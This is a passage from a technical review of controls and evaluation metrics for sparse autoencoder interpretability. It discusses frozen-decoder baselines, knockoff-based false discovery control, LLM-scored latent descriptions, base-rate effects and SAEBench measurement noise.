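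Heap and colleagues propose a rough measure of this. Take the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, and let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is 0 bits if it fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In the trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

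High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the version with noise inputs had consistently high entropy and its latents were close to indescribable. It is more convincing that only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. These latents are good candidates for something the network learned, but the average description score does not reveal them.

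Entropy is still a crude measure. A latent that fires equally on "Security", "security" and "SECURITY" has an entropy of 1.6 bits but is hardly abstract. One that fires on "bank" only when the text is about rivers has an entropy of 0, although it must use the context. A better test for latents like the second would check whether they fire on one use of a token but not another.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

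A random network tests what the language model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and removes learning from parts of the SAE, in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
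- A frozen encoder keeps its random initial weights, so training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B over 500 million tokens of web text. According to the paper's abstract, the controls match fully trained SAEs, with the controls scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a labeled concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact while leaving others unchanged.

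These figures do not all come from the same control. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 look less like a tie:

| SAE | Explained variance | Prediction, one latent | Prediction, five latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
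| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close to it only on prediction, and the soft-frozen decoder falls well behind when the prediction can use five latents.

The frozen encoder also does much worse on descriptions than the headline suggests. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and because the maximum score is 1, at least two thirds of its latents must have scored above 0.7. Learning when each latent should fire therefore clearly improves this score.

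The baseline for the editing score is about 0.5, which an edit that did nothing would get, because the score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The controls came close to them there, but we can learn little about the controls from this because no SAE edited facts successfully.

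In the paper's own tests, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for prediction from one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of these results were easy to achieve because one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and predicted concepts at exactly chance level.

The remaining comparisons do not show a tie either, because each involved only three seeds. For the main prediction scores of 0.72 and 0.69, the spread between seeds gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −0.02 to 0.08. The true difference could be zero, or it could be more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

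An important part of the criticism still holds, because choosing the best of 73,728 latents for each concept gives a respectable prediction score even when every direction is random. A researcher who reports 0.72 as evidence of learned directions has to explain why random directions score 0.69.

### How much a similarity of 0.8 leaves free

The soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score and a description score of 0.88, so much of the argument rests on it. The paper treats its directions as nearly random. But a direction with a similarity of exactly 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

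d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length one perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely for every latent. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, two random directions have a typical similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with a feature is about 29 times that. The latent whose starting point happened to lie closest to the feature could reach about 0.67, just below the threshold of 0.7 at which several studies count two latents as the same.

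The paper calculates that the chance that any latent can point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct but doesn't make the directions meaningless, since a latent whose similarity to the feature is below 0.8 can still contain a large component of it. The encoder can also learn without restriction, so a latent could fire on exactly the right inputs even if its decoder direction is imperfect, and a description score depends only on when the latent fires.

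The paper also tried stricter limits. Here they are together with a fully frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Length of the free part | Explained variance | Prediction, one latent | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
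| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | Up to 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Compared with the first row, letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees (a limit of 0.95) raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. This suggests that a small rotation is enough to learn a great deal, so the soft-frozen decoder is a poor substitute for random directions. The paper instead emphasizes how little the prediction and editing scores change between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. The criticism of the prediction score still holds, because that score doesn't improve until the limit is removed.

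The frozen decoder in the earlier table reached a higher explained variance, 0.57, because its random directions came from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. This makes it a stricter control, since its directions already reflect ordinary correlations in the activations and the comparison tests only the learning of particular directions.

The researchers chose 0.8 because they suspect that the directions in ordinary SAEs barely move from their random starting points, a pattern called lazy training. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, while most directions were still close to where they began. The paper's histograms stop at 10% of training, so they don't show where the directions ended up.

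Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds provides an independent test for lazy training, in which latents stay close to their random starting directions. Suppose that two SAEs start from unrelated random directions and learn the same feature, and that each latent is part feature and part leftover starting direction. If the feature part has length s, the two latents' similarity is about s². A match at 0.7 requires s to be at least 0.84, which leaves a similarity to the starting direction of at most 0.55. Gerasimov and colleagues found matches at that level for about 75% of latents in GPT-2, so most of those latents had moved far from their starting directions. In the Llama 3 SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, only 30% of latents matched, so lazy training could explain many of the rest.

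### Which scores detect an untrained SAE

Researchers can test a score by applying it to SAEs whose quality they already know. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) did this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text. It compared trained SAEs of 128 to 4,096 latents with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. One set of images showed birds with labeled attributes, and the other showed everyday scenes with labeled objects.

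| Score | What it measures | Untrained SAE compared with trained ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATCHScore | F1 between a labeled concept and the best latent, or a group of up to three | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Whether the matched latents respond when an edited image gains or loses the concept | Near zero |
| FMS | How well a predictor can relate latents to concepts | Little different for birds, lower for scenes |
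| MS | How similar the images that activate a latent are | Little different |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same neighbors in the SAE's code | Higher |

The failures make sense because the scores measure properties that an SAE can have without having learned a concept. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so an untrained SAE can easily keep neighboring points close together. The images that activate a random direction may also resemble each other, as Szegedy's group found.

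Klotz and colleagues developed the two scores that passed. The comparison isn't entirely fair to FMS and MS because, as they acknowledge, those scores were meant for individual latents, not for an average over a whole SAE. An untrained SAE is also an easy control to beat, since its encoder is random, and even the frozen encoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did clearly worse than a trained SAE. MATCHScore uses only the latents' firing patterns, so it can't directly distinguish a trained decoder from a frozen one, and nobody has shown that it would separate SAEs that differ in this way.

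Even a passing score needs a baseline. A latent that fires on every image has a recall of 1, and for a concept present in 30% of images its precision is 0.3, which gives an F1 of 0.46. Wider dictionaries also offer more chances for a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE:

adjusted score = score of the trained SAE − score of an untrained SAE

Subtracting the untrained version's score can change which dictionary looks best. If a narrow dictionary scored 0.35 and a wide one 0.40, but their untrained versions scored 0.15 and 0.25, the narrow dictionary would look better because its score rose by 0.20 rather than 0.15.

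Subtracting the score expected by chance doesn't remove every misleading match. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the chance-adjusted score rose with dictionary width up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked at a small width and then fell sharply. Many latents in the wide dictionaries therefore matched an attribute's label without responding properly when the attribute changed.

### False discoveries among thousands of latents

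Most of these controls evaluate a whole SAE. When a researcher instead tests each latent for a connection to a particular label, many can pass by chance. If none of 32,768 latents had any connection to the label, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still pick out about 1,600 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a method that Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has the same correlations with the other variables but contains no extra information about the label. The method has four steps:

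1. Create a knockoff for each latent.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs.
3. For each latent j, subtract the size of its knockoff's coefficient from the size of its own to get Wⱼ.
4. Select every latent with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below.

(1 + number of latents with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of latents with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

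A latent unrelated to the label should score below its knockoff as often as above it, so the number of large negative values is roughly the number of large positive values that are due to luck. The target false discovery rate, q, is the expected share of mistakes among the selected latents.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences, each labeled positive or negative. Of the 512 latents with the highest average activation, the method selected 129 at q = 0.1. The condition implies that at most 11 latents had equally large negative values, and this imbalance is the best evidence that many of the 129 are related to sentiment. Enkhbayar instead emphasizes that the selected latents had an average W 5.4 times the average size of the rejected ones, but selecting the top quarter of Gaussian noise would already give a ratio of 2, and heavier-tailed noise would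 give more.

The guarantee assumes that swapping a latent with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of inputs, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never zero. A model could treat such different variables differently even if neither was related to the label, so the true false discovery rate might be above 10%.

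The question in the paper's title is also broader than the method can answer. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but the method tests only whether they are related to sentiment. A latent that perfectly detected Arabic script would fail the test. So could one of two near-duplicate sentiment latents, because the test measures what a latent adds beyond all the others. Knockoffs limit false discoveries, but a latent they don't select may still be real.

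### Random latents as a control for interventions

Knockoffs don't test whether the network uses a latent. Researchers often test this by patching, which means replacing the latent's value with its value on another input and measuring how much the output changes. Replacing almost any latent changes the output somewhat, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares each candidate with randomly chosen latents from the same SAE.

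The paper studies a small network that forecasts implied volatility, an estimate from option prices of how much a fund's price will move. The usual checks looked encouraging. Five families of concepts reappeared across seeds, and linear probes (simple predictors) using the SAE's latents explained 27% to 49% of the variance in four quantities on new data.

In the patching test, however, only latents for moneyness, the relation between an option's strike price and the current price, had a larger effect than random latents (4.49 times as large). The other four families had average effects at or below the random baseline. So a feature can be stable across seeds and easy to decode without influencing the output more than a random latent does.

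A latent at the baseline can still influence the output. The random latents are also part of the learned code, and some of them may matter a great deal, so a latent at the baseline has a typical effect for that SAE. Testing whether it has any effect at all requires a comparison with how much the output varies when nothing relevant changes.

### Matching the control to the claim

| Claim | Suitable control | What beating it leaves open |
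| --- | --- | --- |
| A layer's neurons are special directions | A random rotation of the layer | Whether some other set of directions is better still |
| A latent responds consistently to something | Shuffled activations or noise inputs | Whether it responds to more than a single token |
| The network learned the feature | The same network with random weights of the same scale | Whether the network uses the feature |
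| The SAE learned useful directions | A frozen decoder with the covariance of the activations | Whether other seeds find the same directions |
| The SAE learned when each latent should fire | A frozen encoder | Whether the decoder directions are right |
| A latent is related to a label | Realistic knockoffs | Whether the relation is causal |
| The network relies on a latent more than on others | The same intervention on random latents | Whether the written description is accurate |

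Many published claims make several assertions at once. "We found the model's feature for deception" implies that the network learned the feature, that the SAE found its direction, and that the network uses it. Getting better results than on a random network supports only the first assertion, so the claim needs at least three controls.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the frozen controls on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and comparing them with the trained SAE separately on each score. Separate comparisons matter because, in the paper's own results, the gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is large for explained variance but small for prediction from one latent. When a gap is small, researchers should also run the score on synthetic data, comparing an SAE that has recovered the true features with one that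 hasn't. If those two score about the same, a tie on a real network isn't evidence for or against the SAE.

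## Descriptions scored by people and by language models

The description scores in the comparison with frozen SAEs came from a language model, which predicted when a latent would fire from its written description. Researchers have used several versions of this test since 2023. Other researchers have asked people to judge the descriptions.

### People with a rubric

Bricken and colleagues had a person rate latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater looked at texts on which a unit was active, tried to explain what they had in common, and gave the unit up to 14 points. The score depended on the rater's confidence in the explanation, how specific the explanation was, how consistently the activations fit it, and whether the next tokens the unit promotes fit it. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about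 it.

A rater who sees only texts that activate a unit can't tell whether its description also fits texts that don't activate it. Replacing the person with a language model doesn't solve this. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o applies a rubric to the contexts that activate each latent most strongly, and the researchers checked its ratings against those of human annotators. But GPT-4o and the annotators could agree perfectly and both miss that a description is far too broad.

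### Simulating the activations

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description.
2. Using only the description, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some test excerpts.
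3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

With a for the true activation, p for the prediction and bars for averages,

score = mean of (a − ā)(p − p̄) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of p)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means the predictions are useless. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them.

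Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers test each description on few excerpts. Random excerpts rarely contain an active token, so researchers usually mix in some of the excerpts that activate the unit most strongly. This reduces the compute needed but makes the test much easier to pass.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a description of an SAE latent should work as a yes-or-no classifier. A latent is zero on almost every token, so most of its variation comes from whether it fires, not how strongly. Their procedure runs as follows:

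1. Run the network and its SAE on 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model with 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and 100 excerpts on which it is silent.
4. For a detection score, ask which excerpts activate the latent. For a fuzzing score, mark some tokens in each excerpt and ask whether the marks are in the right places.

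Detection and fuzzing scores reveal different errors in a description. Suppose a latent fires on the word "bank" in texts about rivers. The description "texts about rivers" could score well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the token. The description "the word 'bank'" would score well on fuzzing but fail detection on any excerpt about money that contains the word.

With Llama 70B as the scoring model, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $680, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. To check the scores against human judgment, Paulo's group had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text to describing the activation of its tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. That is decent agreement, but the ratings measure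 how well a description fits a given text, not how many other texts it would also fit.

### When 95% accuracy means 2%

Suppose a unit is active on 0.1% of tokens. Its description lets a reader recognize 95% of the active tokens (95% sensitivity) and reject 95% of the inactive ones (95% specificity). In a million tokens, the reader would get these results:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
| --- | --- | --- |
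| Reader expects it to fire | 950 | 49,950 |
| Reader expects silence | 50 | 949,050 |

The reader flags 50,900 tokens and is correct on 950 of them, or 1.9%. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, 95% of the flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct on ordinary text, specificity would have to be about 99.9%, or one false alarm per 1,050 inactive tokens.

Some false alarms come from rater mistakes rather than bad descriptions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that paid online raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when asked whether an image contained a concept. At that error rate, even if a unit's description were perfect, a unit that fires on 0.1% of images would fire on only 0.7% of the images that raters flagged as containing the concept. The paper combines several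 ratings using Bayes' rule. If 1% of images contain the concept and three such raters all report seeing it in an image, the probability that it is there is still only about 75%.

### Which metrics notice a bad description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics by making correct descriptions less accurate and checking whether the score fell. Their example is a neuron that fires on images of pets. "Animal" covers all of these images but also bears and flamingos, while "dog" covers only images that fire the neuron but leaves out cats. A good metric should score "pet" higher than either.

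The paper treats the description as a prediction of when the unit fires. Recall is the share of the unit's firings that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting inputs on which the unit fires. In the synthetic tests, the latent was the prediction, so the two terms were swapped. The "missing labels" test randomly removes half of the inputs that fit the description. The "extra labels" test adds an equal number of wrong ones.

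The effect is easy to calculate for a unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs and a description that starts out perfect, with a score of 1 on every metric:

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 |
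| Correlation, 25 strongest and 25 random inputs | about 0.58 | usually 1.00 |

Balanced accuracy barely changes in the last column because only 0.1% of the inactive inputs are wrongly labeled. The last row has the same problem because a random sample of 25 inputs has a 97.5% chance of containing none of the wrongly labeled ones, in which case the test can't distinguish the two descriptions.

The experiments on real units in vision and language models gave similar results. To pass, a metric had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every version of both tests. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. When the labels doubled, recall never fell, balanced accuracy fell for 54% of units, and correlation on strongest-and-random samples fell for 60%. Metrics failed mainly because units fired rarely. In the theoretical version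 of the extra-labels test, every metric except recall detected the extra labels on units that fired on more than 10% of inputs.

These results apply to much of the work on SAEs. People who score descriptions using only the strongest examples are measuring recall. A detection test with equal numbers of active and random inactive excerpts measures something close to balanced accuracy, so it misses most descriptions that are twice as broad as they should be.

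Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. They also checked how well each metric separated right from wrong descriptions for neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 and its strongest-and-random version scored 0.66.

The metrics that pass are harder to use when the scorer makes mistakes. The description in the base-rate example has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, an F1 of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.13. If the 5% false-alarm rate came from errors by the scoring model, the low correlation would be weak evidence about the description. I would still report it, along with an estimate of the scorer's error rate.

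### Near misses, weak activations and better describers

One remedy is to use harder negatives, meaning inputs that resemble the ones that activate the latent but don't activate it. For example, the latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" had the description "stop". Random excerpts hardly ever contain "stop", so with random negatives the description gets a balanced accuracy of nearly 1. If half of the negatives are excerpts like "the bus stop", the score drops to 0.75, and if all of them are, it drops to 0.5, which is chance.

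In November 2026, papers still differed in how they chose negatives. *DECODE* (2026) points out that activating examples alone don't test whether a description is specific, but draws its negatives at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores descriptions separately on random negatives and on excerpts where a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses ten near misses and ten excerpts with zero activation for each feature. It also scores every feature with a description written for a different one, which shows how well a description can score without describing the feature. Scores on near misses depend on how close the near misses are, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers chose their near misses in the same way.

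The choice of positive examples also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest activations were concise and rarely matched inactive text, but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Testing on only the strongest examples would not reveal the missed weaker activations. The label "Arabic script", for example, would look almost perfect on such a test, because that latent's activations on other text are mostly weak.

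None of the scores accounts for description length, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, so long descriptions have an advantage. If a latent fires on commas, Portuguese verbs and the word "cran", a description listing all three could score perfectly, though few people would call the latent interpretable. Limiting length, or plotting score against it, would reveal such cases.

A stronger describing model raises scores even though the latent stays the same. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six models describe the same SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. Their purity score, which measures whether strong activations occur only on the described concept, rose from 0.35 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.66 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 0.73 with GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from replacing very weak models. Paulo's group likewise found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better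 than Llama 3.1 70B, and that both wrote descriptions about as good as a person's. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a latent is uninterpretable if a small model wrote the description.

### The choice of text

A description can also be right about one collection of text and wrong about another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, often shared an obvious pattern, but that the pattern could differ between datasets. They traced this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible English that any dataset covers. Suppose a unit responds to "court" in both law and tennis. In a collection of legal opinions, it would appear to respond only to the legal sense, and new excerpts from the same collection would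 support that mistaken description. The researchers recommend using several datasets.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored latents in Pythia-160M on four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection), general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. The average detection score ranged only from 0.66 to 0.69, but individual latents' scores changed a great deal. Only 15% of the variation in scores came from differences between latents that persisted across corpora. That figure was still only 18% when the researchers drew new examples from the same corpus, so much of the disagreement between corpora could be sampling noise rather than an effect of the dataset.

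The post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) applies the argument to safety. It responds to reports from the company Goodfire that descriptions of individual neurons predict when they fire. The author argues that the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is a weak test. The post suggests trying:

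- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens that cause strange behavior
- system prompts and documents that developers emphasized in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that descriptions fail on such text. It does point out that the usual evidence is weak support for a common use of descriptions. If a latent described as "requests for dangerous information" has only been tested on web pages, we can infer little from its score about how it responds to a jailbreak. The post also proposes a useful comparison between how well the explanation predicts the model's behavior and a baseline of simply reading the prompt.

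### Text that fits but doesn't fire the latent

A description can cover every text that activates a unit and still fit many texts that don't. Early neuron descriptions already had this problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had scored as well explained and found that their descriptions had a precision of only 0.64.

A direct way to test a description is to write new text that matches it and see whether the unit fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE latents. One latent had a description about web development instructions, but texts written to match it produced no activation. Another, described as being about third-person singular verbs, actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles.

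Puri's group call their version of this test "clarity". It compares activations on texts written from the description with activations on random texts, and runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation. With the group's own descriptions, average clarity was 0.57 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.46 for one with about 65,000. With Neuronpedia's descriptions, the averages were 0.43 and 0.29. Many latents had low clarity even though their descriptions did reasonably well on natural text. For example, a latent that fires on "under someone's belt" had the description "belt". The researchers suspect that wider SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact trigger harder to put into words.

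A failure of this kind may come from the description or the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these causes by testing the latent without a description. They give a language model 15 excerpts that activate the latent and have the model write ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. This differs from the sensitivity of a description in the base-rate example.

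They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good enough, human raters compared 62 of the failures with the original excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. The raters called 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

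The abstract describes "many" interpretable latents as having poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6%. Some of those are also due to chance, because each latent was tested on only ten texts, and one that fires on 70% of suitable texts has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 worst cases. However, the researchers could test only about a fifth of the latents they sampled. They excluded latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened excerpts, and poor sensitivity could be more common among these. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider.

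Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for a cause in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active. Among rare latents (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), the share that did fell as k increased:

| k | Rare latents still active after a paraphrase |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

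Reconstruction improved over the same range. Dictionary width made almost no difference, but the widest dictionary had only 12,288 latents, so this doesn't contradict the decline that Tian and colleagues found in much larger ones. Latents drop out more often at larger k because a larger k admits latents that barely make the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push them below it. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it dropped out 0.6% of the time.

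Some of these losses are legitimate, since a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. But the pattern complicates the earlier advice to err on the high side when choosing L0, because a larger k may give the latents better directions while making the rare ones less reliable.

A description that is too narrow can pass a test with generated text, because the text covers only part of what fires the unit. For example, "dog" would pass for the pet neuron. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the description fits natural text that fires the unit and whether text that fits the description fires the unit.

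### What a high average supports

Suppose an SAE has an average detection score of 0.90, and the researchers sampled its latents at random and used held-out text. This score supports the modest claim that the descriptions usually help this scoring model tell active excerpts from the kind of inactive excerpts the researchers chose.

An average score is much weaker evidence about any single latent than about the whole set. An average of 0.9 could mean that four fifths of the latents score 1.0 and the rest 0.5. Picking the best scorers doesn't guarantee good descriptions either. When Puri and colleagues selected the top 10% of a set of Llama 3.1 8B neurons by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness (whether strong activations reliably contain the concept) improved only slightly, and purity got worse.

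The average may also leave out the hardest cases. On the 10-million-token sample that Paulo's group used, 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 fired 200 times or fewer, and 15% never fired. *ScopeSAE* samples its 100 latents from those that passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts. An average score of 0.90 over the half of a dictionary that passed a filter can't support a claim about the whole dictionary.

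A high average score doesn't show that the network learned the features or uses them, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score about as well. A latent with a low score can still be meaningful. Paulo and colleagues describe one with a detection score of only 0.6 that has no simple description in terms of its inputs, but that makes the model produce words about reputation when it is active.

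The evidence a description needs depends on how it will be used. A researcher browsing a dictionary for ideas can tolerate many wrong descriptions. But a researcher who uses one latent as a fraud alarm needs to know what share of fraudulent messages trigger it and what share of its alarms are false, both measured on the kind of text it will monitor.

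## Benchmarks, prediction tasks and interventions

An accurate description of a latent lets a person predict when it fires. Researchers also want to use latents for other purposes, such as detecting a concept in a text or changing what a model writes. They can test these uses without knowing the true features.

### What the tests ask of an SAE

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced what has become the standard collection of such tests and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Besides a description score, it includes these five:

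| Test | What the researcher does | What a high score means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction | The model still predicts the next token well |
| Sparse probing | Picks the k latents that differ most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a classifier on them | A few latents are enough to detect the concept |
| RAVEL | Copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |
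| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Sets to zero the latents that matter most to the classifier for one profession | That classifier gets worse and those for other professions don't |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a profession classifier on data where profession and gender coincide, then sets the gender latents to zero | The classifier relies less on gender |

Loss recovered compares the model's normal loss H with its loss H* when it uses the reconstruction and its loss H₀ when the activations are set to zero:

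loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Suppose these losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12. The score is 9.3/9.5, or 0.98, which looks nearly perfect because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. But a loss increase of 0.2 means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is about 18% lower.

The TPP score is the accuracy lost by the targeted classifier minus the average accuracy lost by the others. The SCR score is the fraction of the accuracy lost to biased training data that removing the latents restores. If the biased classifier is 65% accurate on balanced data, an unbiased one is 95% accurate, and removing the latents raises the biased one to 74%, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

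Some of these tests ignore half of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, so that every latent fired as before but contributed some other latent's direction. A second control had random weights and the same L0:

| SAE | Sparse probing, k = 5 | Description score | RAVEL | SCR, 10 latents removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
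| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and the description score both depend only on when latents fire, so neither can support a claim about directions. Random weights give fairly good probing scores, as the frozen decoders do.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual values of L0. This is good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better performance on other measures. It is weaker evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better overall, because the five measures include TPP and SCR, and Chanin audited the benchmark and found serious problems with both.

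### How much a score varies by chance

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and changed only the random seed of the evaluation. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in its scores is noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs that have each been tested once is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

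The factor √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 for 95% confidence because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
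| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, a reliable difference would have to be almost as large as the score itself.

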